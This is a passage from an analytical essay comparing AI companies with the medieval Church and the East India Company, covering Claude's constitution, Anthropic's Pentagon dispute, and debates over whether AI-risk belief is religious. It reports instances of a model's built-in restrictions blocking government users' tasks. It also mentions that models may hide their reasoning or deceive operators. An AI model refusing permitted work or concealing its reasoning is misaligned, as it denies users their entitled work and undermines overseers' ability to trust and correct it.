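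The mechanism depends mainly on people having no good substitute, and open-weight models already provide one for most everyday uses. It could still operate where being a few months behind the best models matters, as it might in cyber defence. It could also return for everyone if developers stopped publishing strong open-weight models or governments stopped them from doing so.

The English Reformation shows how the second of these might happen. The king replaced the pope in deciding who could read scripture. The Preamble's *The Next Enlightenment* tells the story of William Tyndale, who translated the New Testament into English and was strangled and burned for heresy. In this account, Anne Boleyn gave Henry VIII another of Tyndale's books, which argued that kings and not popes had authority over their realms. Henry went on to do much of what The Preamble credits to the press and says "no monarch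 or priest ever could" do. In 1538 his government ordered parish churches to provide an English Bible, and in 1543 Parliament forbade most women, apprentices and labourers to read it.

This is compatible with Rubin's evidence that presses helped make cities Protestant. It suggests that open-weight models could weaken AI companies without giving the public much power. With AI, the state would decide who may run a model, and flyingpenguin already complains about an export ban that restricts this.

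### Model constitutions and older texts

The Church also held power through its written rules, which can be compared with the constitutions written for AI models. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes it as a text of more than 20,000 words, with seven absolute prohibitions and at least fourteen values that Claude must weigh against one another. The constitution also ranks those whose instructions Claude should consider, with Anthropic first, then businesses that build on Claude, and then ordinary users.

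Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the text reads less like a charter than like a "character bible", the document screenwriters use to define a character. He suggests that the nearest precedents might be religious texts or the founding documents of states. These differ greatly, so it helps to compare them by who can change the text and who can make the person in charge follow it.

| Text | Main purpose | Who can change it | Who interprets it | Check on those in charge |
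|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval canon law | Governs conduct and settles disputes in the Church | Popes and councils | Church courts, with appeal to Rome | Weak: no court stood above the pope, though a council deposed two claimants to the papacy in 1415 and 1417 |
| Rule of St Benedict, sixth century | Forms the character of monks and orders their day | Not the abbot | The abbot, who must consult the monks on important matters | The abbot must also obey the Rule, and the bishop can block a corrupt choice of abbot |
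| United States Constitution | Divides and limits power | Usually Congress and three-quarters of the states | Courts, in the last resort | Courts, elections and impeachment |
| Claude's constitution | Shapes the model's character and priorities | Anthropic | Anthropic, and Claude when it acts | Claude may refuse, but Anthropic can retrain it |

The monastic rule is the closest parallel in purpose. Benedict's Rule sets out twelve steps of humility and often leaves the abbot to judge what a particular monk needs. Anthropic likewise prefers good judgement to a long list of fixed rules. But unlike a model, a newcomer to a monastery had a trial period, hearing the whole Rule read three times over a year and remaining free to leave before making any promise.

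The texts also take effect differently. Benedict could only persuade or discipline readers who were free to disobey, whereas training changes the model itself. This could make Claude more faithful to its constitution than any monk was to the Rule. It could also leave a gap between the text and the model's behaviour that is hard to detect, because reasoning models "don't always say what they think", a warning from Anthropic that Klaassen and Schroeder cite.

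On the legal website Lawfare, Klaassen and Schroeder object to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution". They argue that a state's constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, and that different people write, enforce and interpret the laws. Anthropic does all three, so by using the word it claims the legitimacy of public law without the accountability. The two also say that customers' rights depend on contracts and usage policies, not on the constitution. Anthropic's spokesperson has acknowledged that models for the American military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution".

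Their complaint about the word "constitution" is weaker than their complaint about power. They accept that clubs and associations have constitutions, and Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic also uses the word to mean what constitutes Claude. Calling the document a rule or a charter would leave Anthropic just as free to rewrite it. Similarly, canon law was certainly law, but it did little to protect anyone in dispute with the pope, who was its chief legislator and highest judge.

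Canon law let outsiders argue from texts that no living pope had written. From the twelfth century, universities trained lawyers who could cite scripture and old church councils. Claude's constitution gives outsiders no equivalent. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi observes that the text does not specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He suggests that Anthropic should always consult Amanda Askell, the philosopher who led the work on it, and the latest Claude Opus model, and should announce publicly if it overrules either. That would inform outsiders of a change but give them no power to stop it. He also expects discussion of the constitution to spread through future models' training data, so Anthropic could not easily revise it without those models learning of the change.

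The most unusual check in the constitution is Claude itself. According to Rozenshtein, Claude can refuse even Anthropic's instructions if it judges them sufficiently unethical, and the constitution lists an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic among the worst outcomes. thezvi compares ethics in this arrangement to a Roman tribune, an official who could veto the acts of other officials. But Anthropic can retrain Claude, whereas the Senate could not retrain a tribune. Anthropic also asks Claude in the constitution not to resist its decisions about shutdown and retraining, so the veto lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it.

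A text restrains its author only if someone else can interpret it and enforce that interpretation. Claude's constitution does not yet meet that condition, but monastic history suggests one way to meet it. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council told monasteries that did not already hold regional meetings to do so every three years and to appoint visitors to inspect the houses. The AI equivalent would be outside inspectors with the right to check whether a company had trained its model on the text it published. The medieval example shows only that such an arrangement is possible, and we would need separate evidence that it worked.

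### Rivalry with rulers

In *Brève théologie politique de l'intelligence artificielle*, the historian Guilhot (2026) compares the present with a quarrel of 1245, when the emperor Frederick II accused Pope Innocent IV of meddling in imperial politics. Guilhot sees a similar conflict today between President Trump and Pope Leo XIV. In this comparison the Church keeps its own role, and the technology companies are a rival moral authority because they claim for their language models the authority of the divine Word. Guilhot thinks that Catholic doctrine obliges the Church to oppose them. The earlier quarrel is not an encouraging precedent for the Church, which has no army. Innocent declared Frederick deposed in the summer of 1245, but Frederick fought on until his death in 1250.

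The investiture contest is a better case for studying how such a conflict ends, because it produced a written compromise. German bishops governed land and supplied the king with soldiers, so the king wanted to choose them, but the pope wanted them to answer to the Church. The king customarily handed each new bishop a ring and staff, the symbols of a bishop's spiritual office, and Pope Gregory VII tried to stop this.

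When Gregory excommunicated Henry IV in 1076, he also released Henry's subjects from their oaths. The German princes then told Henry to get himself absolved within a year or lose the throne. In January 1077 he waited as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa until Gregory relented and absolved him. But Henry set up a rival pope in 1080 and took Rome in 1084, and Gregory died in exile the following year.

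Their successors settled the matter in the Concordat of Worms in 1122. The emperor Henry V gave up investing bishops with the ring and staff and promised free elections of bishops. Pope Calixtus II agreed that elections in Germany could take place in the emperor's presence, and that the emperor could grant the bishop's lands and secular powers with a sceptre. The agreement separated the bishop's religious office from his lands and secular powers, which both sides had treated as a single thing to be won or lost. Church lawyers had been working out this distinction for decades.

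The nearest equivalent of the bishop in AI is a model that works for the state but follows rules written by a company. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's contracts ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, as Klaassen and Schroeder recount. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California court ruled against a parallel designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Their concern is much like Henry IV's worry about bishops who took their orders from Rome.

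The comparison suggests that the two sides might negotiate separately over parts of the question, such as how a company trains a military model and what the military may do with it. Anthropic has already moved some way in this direction. Its court filings describe the government's version of Claude as "less prone to refuse requests" that the company would prohibit for civilians.

The comparison breaks down because Anthropic has less power over the American government, and less protection from it, than the pope had with Henry. When the pope excommunicated Henry, he also released Henry's subjects from their allegiance, which hurt Henry because German princes already wanted to be rid of him and could use it against him. Anthropic has no such power. The pope also had allies and territory outside Germany, while Anthropic is an American company that has to obey American courts.

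Above all, a government can replace a company far more easily than an emperor could replace a pope. Henry's rival pope was of limited use because much of Europe refused to recognise him, whereas a rival company's model only has to do the job. A compromise like the Concordat of Worms therefore requires each side to hold something that the other cannot get elsewhere. That would be true of AI if one company moved far ahead of the rest, or if all the leading companies refused the same demand. The government has little reason to compromise while several companies sell models of similar quality and at least one accepts its terms.

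flyingpenguin follows the rivalry further, through the princes who seized Church lands to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, and presents that peace as the "disestablishment" that AI now needs. But Westphalia did not separate church and state. It kept official churches in the German territories and settled most disputes over their property by going back to who had held it in 1624. A writer who wants a precedent for keeping AI companies apart from the state would do better with the American First Amendment of 1791, which forbade Congress to establish a religion.

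England had reached a settlement over bishops in 1107. Henry I stopped giving new bishops their ring and staff but still required them to do homage for their lands, and in practice he kept much of his influence over who was chosen. If Anthropic continues to apply its constitution to the public's version of its AI while the Pentagon decides how the military's version behaves, the result will look more like the English settlement than the German one.

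## Comparing AI companies with the East India Company

Writers who think AI companies are turning into governments tend to compare them with the East India Company instead of the Church, because the Company had its own soldiers and courts. Medieval popes relied on lay rulers for physical force, much as Anthropic relies on American courts to defend it against the Pentagon.

### Two versions of the comparison

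In 2025 the political scientist Allison Stanger compared technology firms with the East India Company in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* reproduces long extracts from it. Stanger argues that the Company took over the work of government gradually, as each commercial success justified a new power, and that technology firms are now doing the same in months. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran for the Trump administration. DOGE began by looking for waste in federal payment systems, and within weeks its staff could reportedly alter government databases. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quotes her warning of "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns".

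The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, published his version of the comparison in the *New York Times* in August 2026 (reprinted in DT Next). He stresses control of choke points. In the 1710s the Dutch East India Company carried about 72 per cent of the seaborne trade around the Cape of Good Hope, and in 2025 SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything put into orbit. He also compares their political influence. About 40 per cent of British MPs owned Company shares, while today's biggest technology firms retain roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress.

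In his 2019 book *The Anarchy*, quoted by History News Network, Dalrymple called modern corporations "tame beasts" compared with the East India Company. He now thinks that passage belongs to a more innocent age, largely because Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network.

These essays combine at least three mechanisms. A company can have any one of them without the others, and each needs different evidence. Dependence on a company's infrastructure gives it power if users cannot switch to something else. Capturing revenue requires the ability to make people pay. Political influence requires legislators who gain when the company does.

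Some of the most striking figures are not evidence for any of them. Dalrymple notes that Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion is roughly Germany's gross domestic product. But market value is what investors will pay for a share in all of a company's future profits, while gross domestic product is one year's output. He makes a fairer comparison when he writes that the Company spent about £8.5 million a year in Britain, about a quarter of the government's annual spending.

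### From a charter to an empire

The East India Company's charters gave it more power than Stanger describes. According to Stanger, the charter of 1600 allowed the Company to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests, and "Nothing more". Srivastava (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, reports that from 1600 the Company could also make laws, punish offenders and wage war using the Crown's ships. In 1661 it gained the right to raise its own forces and to make peace with non-Christian rulers. The king gave it Bombay in 1669, and by 1677 it could mint money. The Crown granted these powers openly, long before the Company had shown it could govern a large territory.

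Its power in India also depended on the Mughal emperor, who granted it a trading licence in 1717. In 1756 the nawab (ruler) of Bengal captured its fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive retook the town in January 1757 and defeated the nawab at Plassey in June. After another victory at Buxar in 1764, the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the emperor in 1765.

Modern Diplomacy's *The New East India Companies* (2026) says the Company governed India "not through military conquests" but because local leaders came to depend on its commercial and political networks. This claim is half right. Clive won at Plassey partly because Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, had secretly agreed to change sides. But the Company needed an army to make use of that agreement, and it fought several more wars to keep and extend its gains.

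Stanger also writes that few people at the time noticed power shifting to the Company, but in a trial of 1683–84, lawyers for an unlicensed trader complained that its powers made it "a sort of republic for the management of trade". In 1767, two years after the Bengal grant, Parliament inquired into who was entitled to the revenues. The Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, which was 7 or 8 per cent of the annual revenue that Clive later claimed for it. Parliament knew what was happening and took a share of the money. This complicates the use of the Company's history to argue for making AI companies more transparent, because a well-informed government may still prefer the income.

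The payments soon stopped. Wars, corruption and a famine that killed perhaps a fifth of Bengal's people ruined the Company's finances, and in 1772 it asked for a rescue. Parliament lent it about £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which made Warren Hastings governor-general of Bengal. When Parliament set up the supervisory board in 1784, it also forbade the Company to pursue schemes of conquest, but the conquests continued. By 1803 the Company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

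The House of Commons impeached Hastings, and the Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a seven-year trial. The Crown did not take over the government of India until 1858, and the Company closed in 1874. Dalrymple concludes that states can master corporations, but he counts 85 years between the state's first act and its last. He also observes that the economic exploitation of India continued much as before. So even if the state does take over AI companies, the public might not be better off.

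### What the directors claimed

Srivastava, a political scientist, asked whether the Company thought of itself as sovereign and whether this affected how Parliament treated it. She collected the records of all 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Since the directors met three times a week, the minutes are a close record of their concerns.

The term "sovereignty" was not yet well established, so searching the minutes for it was not enough. She counted a discussion whenever the Company's sovereignty was an agenda item, and included claims that the directors expressed in the language of "rights". Her chart of these discussions from 1750 to 1775 peaks around peace agreements with French and Dutch rivals and around the Bengal grant, with the highest peak in 1773, the year of the Regulating Act.

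Srivastava concludes that the Company first treated its authority as a privilege delegated by the Crown and later as a right of its own. In a 1698 petition the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances", but in the 1770s they spoke only of rights. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country", without saying that anyone had delegated this power to them. Hastings went further, claiming that his authority over Benares came from Mughal law, not from any Act of Parliament. Edmund Burke, who led the prosecution of Hastings, replied that he was claiming "the very power of that sovereign who calls him to account".

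Srivastava argues that war changed the Company's view of itself because it had to state in every peace negotiation what it owned and by what right. Parliament, which had tolerated a vague division of authority, could not accept a rival sovereign based in London. Historians had usually attributed Parliament's regulation of the Company to misrule, and Srivastava adds the Company's claim to independent authority as a further cause.

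The change is clearer in what Clive and Hastings said than in what the directors said. The directors were still appealing to "the Law of the Land" in the 1770s, and were again defending their "rights and privileges" in 1783. Part of the claim is also older than the conquest of Bengal, because the directors had argued as early as the 1680s that the authority of Crown and Parliament ended at the borders of England and Wales.

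It is also hard to show that the claim provoked Parliament. Parliament could instead have caused the peak in 1773, because directors would naturally discuss their rights when it was about to limit them. The events of 1767 are better evidence, since the inquiry came after the directors claimed the Bengal revenues for the Company alone. But they were claiming a great deal of money as well as authority, and Parliament could have objected to either.

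If Srivastava is right, the warning sign today would be a company that claims authority no government gave it. A few technology investors do talk this way. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) describes a movement for "network-states", private territories that would seek diplomatic recognition. One founder went to Greenland to try to buy it and found that the Greenlanders "do not want to be bought". In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies with enough land and money set up local governments, with their own taxes and courts, but soon backed down. So far these are ambitions, and the people behind them are mostly investors and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, not the developers of leading AI models.

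### Comparing the powers one by one

The table compares the powers that made the Company unusual with those of today's AI companies.

| Power | East India Company | AI companies | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed force | About 200,000 soldiers by 1803 | No armies, though some supply the state's | Breaks the mechanism of conquest |
| Taxation | Collected Bengal's taxes from 1765 | Depend on customers, contracts and investors | Breaks the capture of revenue |
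| Courts | Ran its own courts in India | Can close accounts, but ordinary courts can overrule them | Weakens their control over users |
| Territory | Bengal, and later much of India | Data centres on land that states govern | Leaves nobody for them to tax |
| Monopoly by charter | Sole English right to trade with India until 1813 | No legal monopoly, and several strong rivals | Weakens dependence, but also removes a way for the state to control them |
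| Infrastructure | Ships, ports and forts | Cloud computing and AI models | Changes the form of dependence |
| Expertise | Officials who knew Indian politics, months away from London | Staff who know how the models work | Changes the form of dependence |

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that AI companies cannot collect taxes. Bengal's taxes helped the East India Company pay for soldiers, who could conquer more land to tax, so the Company could expand without persuading customers to buy anything. AI companies receive tax money through government contracts, but governments can cancel those contracts.

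AI companies have no armies, which matters when comparing them with the East India Company's rule in Bengal, but not when comparing their influence in Washington with the Company's influence in London. The Company fought and taxed in India, but it never used its soldiers against Parliament. Its power in Britain came from its wealth, its shareholders in the Commons and the revenue it brought home.

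Stanger conflates these two relationships when she uses DOGE as an example. She compares the Company's takeover of a foreign government with events inside the American one, which breaks the analogy in the same way as letting the priest stand for two different people. Musk also had access to federal systems because the president had put him in charge of DOGE. The president could take that authority back, whereas the Mughal emperor had no army that could recover Bengal.

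AI companies have no charter, and so no legal protection from competitors, which makes them weaker than the Company was. But the Company's charter had to be renewed, and Parliament used the renewals of 1813 and 1833 to take away its trading rights. With no charter to renew, an American government that wants similar concessions from an AI company has to pass a new law, offer a contract or use a power it already has.

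The closest parallel is that overseers rely on the expertise of the people they oversee. A letter to India and its reply took about ten months, so officials there could start and end a war before the directors in London could respond. In 1782 the directors agreed to dismiss Hastings, then reversed the decision two months later because the war was at a critical point and he was handling it well. Regulators often depend on AI companies to tell them what a model can do, even though no such distance separates them. Stanger makes the related point that a company can change its software overnight, while a congressional inquiry takes months.

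### Power through infrastructure

The usual reply to these differences is that control of infrastructure has replaced armies and taxes. Alina Utrata, a contributor to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, gives the most precise version of this argument. A company that runs a system the state depends on can switch it off, while one that lobbies or threatens to move its investment still has to persuade an official to act.

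Her example is Starlink in Ukraine. She writes that in 2022 Musk disabled access to the satellites to prevent a Ukrainian attack, while Dalrymple writes that he declined to enable coverage near Crimea. The difference matters legally and morally, but in both accounts one businessman, without persuading anyone in Ukraine's government, limited what its army could do.

Starlink is a satellite network, however, and the argument does not apply equally to every AI company. It applies best to cloud computing, the rented storage and processing that many governments now use to run their services. Sarah Logan, another contributor, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold 63 per cent of the world market. Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud, and European attempts to build an alternative have so far failed. All three firms also develop AI, but this part of their power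 comes from owning the computers, and a company that only supplies a model is easier to replace.

A state can also order a company to cut off access. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models, and developers in India lost access overnight. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company acted in India and London found out months later, whereas here Washington made the decision and Anthropic carried it out. The episode supports Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler's argument in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that rivalry with China is drawing technology firms into the service of the American state.

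It may make little difference to India whether the decision came from a company or from Washington, since dependence on foreign infrastructure is dangerous in both cases. But for the question of who holds power over AI, the order is evidence against the view that infrastructure makes companies independent of their own government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that resembled the investiture contest also tests this comparison, because in it an AI company refused its own government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop its restrictions, and Anthropic dropped all but two, those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

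On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the formal designations followed in March.

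The two courts that have ruled on the designations disagree about the government's motives. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

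The two designations rest on different laws, so both rulings can stand for now. Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, thought the statute at issue there covered sabotage and similar interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic objected in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

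The courts' findings about Claude matter more for the comparison than who wins. The California court found that Anthropic has no access to the government's version once the Pentagon has installed it, cannot see how the Pentagon uses it, and has no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. The restrictions were only terms in a contract, and in this case the company had no way to switch the model off.

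The appeals court was more worried about what Anthropic trains into the model before delivery. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and the California court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it. The concern is still reasonable in principle, because a company that shapes a model's judgement could influence what an army does without touching the model again. The East India Company had no power quite like that. A presidential memo of June 2026 requires suppliers to get approval before disabling or modifying a model that the military relies on. As Constantin describes it, the rule would do little about values that the company had already trained in.

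On the whole, the dispute looks like a state disciplining a supplier. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said that by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. Even the California court that ruled for Anthropic said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so a complete victory would not give the company a say in how the military uses AI. Dalrymple agrees, writing that the American state "retains the whip hand". He adds that Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain the East India Company's violence, whereas the Trump administration intervened to remove restraints on violence that Anthropic had set.

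Parliament had less leverage in 1773. When it declared that the Company's territories belonged to the state, the directors threatened to refuse the rescue. The prime minister, Lord North, then dropped the question of who owned Bengal and left the monopoly alone, because it was the main way to bring Indian money to Britain. North had no other company to turn to, whereas the Pentagon had other AI companies, as Hegseth said at the February meeting.

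Some of the evidence points the other way. The Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic's new model, Mythos, so it had not found the company entirely replaceable. Trump also responded as if he faced a rival, accusing Anthropic of trying to "DICTATE HOW OUR GREAT MILITARY FIGHTS AND WINS WARS". But Anthropic made no claim like Clive's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the day before that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the company had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It claimed the right to refuse certain work, as any contractor might.

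The case therefore says little about a company without close competitors, whose refusal would put the government in a position more like North's.

### How companies and states strengthen each other

Asking whether the company or the state is winning also leaves out the years when each strengthened the other. Singh and Reuel sort these relationships into four types: a company can strengthen or weaken a state, and a state can strengthen or weaken a company. They illustrate the types with recent cases. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, strengthens its government by censoring its models' answers and supplying surveillance systems. The European Union weakens technology companies with rules and fines. The Trump administration strengthens AI companies by removing regulations and supporting Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. Meta's platforms weakened Russia's control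 of information, and Russia also used them to interfere in American elections.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon moved through most of these types in about a year. The 2025 contract strengthened Anthropic, and Claude strengthened the military. Anthropic's refusal then limited what the military could do with Claude, and the designation damaged Anthropic. The scheme is useful here because the dispute grew out of cooperation. The Pentagon would have had little reason to threaten Anthropic if it had not wanted Claude.

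A single decision can also fit two of Singh and Reuel's categories. The settlement of 1773 kept the East India Company in operation and put it under closer supervision. The categories can describe both effects but cannot predict which will last, because almost any dealing between a company and a state fits at least one category. Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they have no measure of how much power shifts and that they leave out how companies and states respond to each other.

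Those responses can matter more than the original decision. To help the Company repay its loan, Parliament also passed the Tea Act of 1773, which let it ship unsold tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there. That December, protesters threw the Company's tea into Boston harbour. The colonists had been quarrelling with Parliament over taxes for years, so Dalrymple oversimplifies when he says that the act lost Britain thirteen colonies. Still, the act shows a government taking a serious political risk to keep one company solvent. Stargate could create a similar problem. If the American government comes to rely on a few heavily indebted AI companies, it may have to rescue them, and it could then impose conditions on them or find itself making policy for their benefit.

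## When belief in powerful AI is called a religion

Comparisons with the Church and the East India Company are mostly about what AI companies can do, but people also use religious history to explain or dismiss what others believe about AI. This affects who holds power, because governments have to decide whose warnings and promises to act on, and calling a belief a religion is a quick way to exclude the people who hold it.

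Both sides of the dispute over AI's dangers accuse their opponents of holding religious beliefs about AI. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that the suspect had feared human extinction from AI, and that the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". The philosopher Émile Torres thinks Andreessen's side belongs to the same faith. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL, which Torres calls a "secular religion". The movements include transhumanism, which hopes to overcome the limits of the human body through technology, and effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

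### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls belief in powerful AI a religion may mean that the belief descends from religion, that the people who hold it behave like a religious community, or that it is false. None of these claims implies the others, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a belief that descends from religion can still be true. Johannes Kepler found mathematical order in the planets' orbits, which he had looked for because he thought God had put it there.

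Torres supports the claim that this belief descends from religion by pointing to parallels. Some people who expect a Singularity also hope for immortality, an end to suffering, and resurrection for those who have their bodies frozen. Parallels alone are weak evidence, because people everywhere fear death and could arrive at these hopes separately. Evidence of contact between religion and transhumanism is stronger. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term "transhumanism" in 1957, also introduced the English edition of a book by Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who thought technology was joining human minds into a planetary brain. Torres left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism, which they say filled "a religion-shaped hole".

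Part of the belief in powerful AI probably has religious ancestors, but the philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account leaves out the many strands of AI's history that don't fit it. The use of religious vocabulary doesn't show whether the belief is religious. *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* (Balwit, 2026) describes a running joke that AI researchers are "building God". Balwit, who works for Anthropic's chief executive, has met nobody who means it literally.

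The legal scholar Isaac Barnes May offers a test for the claim about behaviour in Canopy Forum's *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture* (2025). Drawing on a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation, American courts often ask whether a belief system deals with fundamental questions, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as rituals or clergy. May applies these criteria to effective altruism and to rationalism, a movement that grew up around the web forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason. He finds that both address humanity's ultimate fate and offer a broad account of reality, with a canon of books. They also have rituals of a sort, including a pledge to give away 10 per cent of one's income, the same share as a tithe. May admits that outward signs are the hardest criterion for them to meet.

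May worries that one community could capture AI policy. If its members run the conferences, staff the university centres and sit on company boards, officials may mistake its view for a consensus. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted on a *New York Times* podcast that AI would transform the world by 2027 or 2028. The podcast billed him as an "AI researcher" and did not mention his ties to effective altruism. May compares him to the evangelist Billy Graham, who predicted in 1951 that the world would end within two years.

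The argument about capture is good, but it would apply equally to a political party or a circle of former colleagues. In each case, the remedy is to disclose the ties and invite other experts. Calling the community a religion also suggests that its reasons are matters of faith that outsiders cannot assess. That may be true of the idea that we live in a computer simulation, which May counts among the community's beliefs, but not of the claim that an AI model will deceive its operators, because outsiders can test models for that.

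In *The AI messiah*, Briggs (2022) comes closest to arguing that the belief is false. He thinks that most arguments for large investments in AI safety have the same form as a preacher's claim that God may arrive within decades and will bring heaven or hell, depending on how well we prepare. Past claims of this form have all been wrong, so he gives new ones almost no weight.

This is a base-rate argument, so it depends on the reference class. Prophecies about godlike beings have a terrible record, but technical warnings of an unprecedented danger have a mixed one, which includes the physicists who warned about atomic bombs and the doctors who warned about a new virus in January 2020. There is also a problem with counting failed predictions of extinction. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a contest essay that shares much of Briggs's suspicion, points out that anyone alive to count them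 would find that every prediction had failed, whatever the true risk had been. The record is more informative about prophecies that people would have survived to see fulfilled, such as the return of Christ.

### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. The origin of the bans is irrelevant because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful.

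Boudry thinks a belief's origins matter when there is no independent evidence for it. At a Ouija séance, people rest their hands on a cup, which moves and spells out words. Psychologists have found that the participants move it themselves, with muscle movements too small to notice. This doesn't prove that there are no ghosts, but it removes the reason to think one was in the room, because the cup would have moved without one.

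Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out this better argument in two premises:

1. *Causal premise:* a certain process explains why a person holds the belief.
2. *Epistemic premise:* that process does not track the truth.

The person is therefore not justified in holding the belief. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. For AI, the argument would be that people from Christian cultures expect history to end in judgement or paradise, and would have attached this expectation to AI even if AI were harmless.

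To support the causal premise, a critic has to show that religious expectation explains the belief so fully that evidence and argument contributed nothing. Showing that religion played some part is not enough. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics, but as Kahane points out, this casts no doubt on relativity. Researchers could test this premise. If religion fully explains the belief, people raised outside the Abrahamic religions should worry much less about AI after hearing the same arguments, and people who hold the belief should not change their minds when the evidence about AI changes.

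It is hard to tell from one person's history whether belief in powerful AI is religious. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, wrote that the Singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. He now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. His defenders can say that arguments changed his mind, while his critics can say that he kept a religious expectation that a single event will decide everything and changed only whether he thinks it will be good or bad.

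Financial interest may be a likelier source of distortion than religion. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls these beliefs cult-like, but also notes that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends heavily on the claim that the industry is about to create AI at or above human level. Shareholders have a motive to believe this whether or not it is true. A financial motive is also easier to test for than a religious inheritance, because a researcher can compare shareholders with equally well-informed people who have no stake.

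Even a successful debunking argument shows only that someone lacks a good reason for a belief, not that the belief is false. Such arguments can also be made against people who reject the belief. The contest essayist admits to being extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative, and someone like that would tend to dismiss even a sound warning if it resembled one.

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, doubts that debunking arguments achieve even this much. Critics can rarely judge whether a way of forming beliefs is reliable without assuming something about the beliefs in dispute. If AI safety researchers say that the arguments convinced them, a critic who calls those arguments a cover for religious feeling has already assumed that they are bad. The critic's own standards of knowledge also have accidental origins, so the same debunking argument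 counts against them too. But Srinivasan thinks it still challenges believers, who must suppose that they were lucky in the influences that shaped them.

Evidence that anyone can check offers a way out of this circle. OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had accessed American government websites is a small piece of evidence about whether companies can control their systems, regardless of whether beliefs about powerful AI draw on Christian ideas of the apocalypse.

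### Moynihan's reply

One may also accept the resemblance but deny that it settles the question. Moynihan, in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, finds many echoes of Christian thought in discussions of AI. Late medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God of unlimited power, and distinguished what God could do from what God had chosen to do. AI researchers similarly distinguish what a superintelligence could do from what it would do if it were "aligned", meaning that it served human values. AI researchers may not have inherited the distinction from theology, since anyone who thinks about an agent far more powerful than themselves will soon ask what restrains it.

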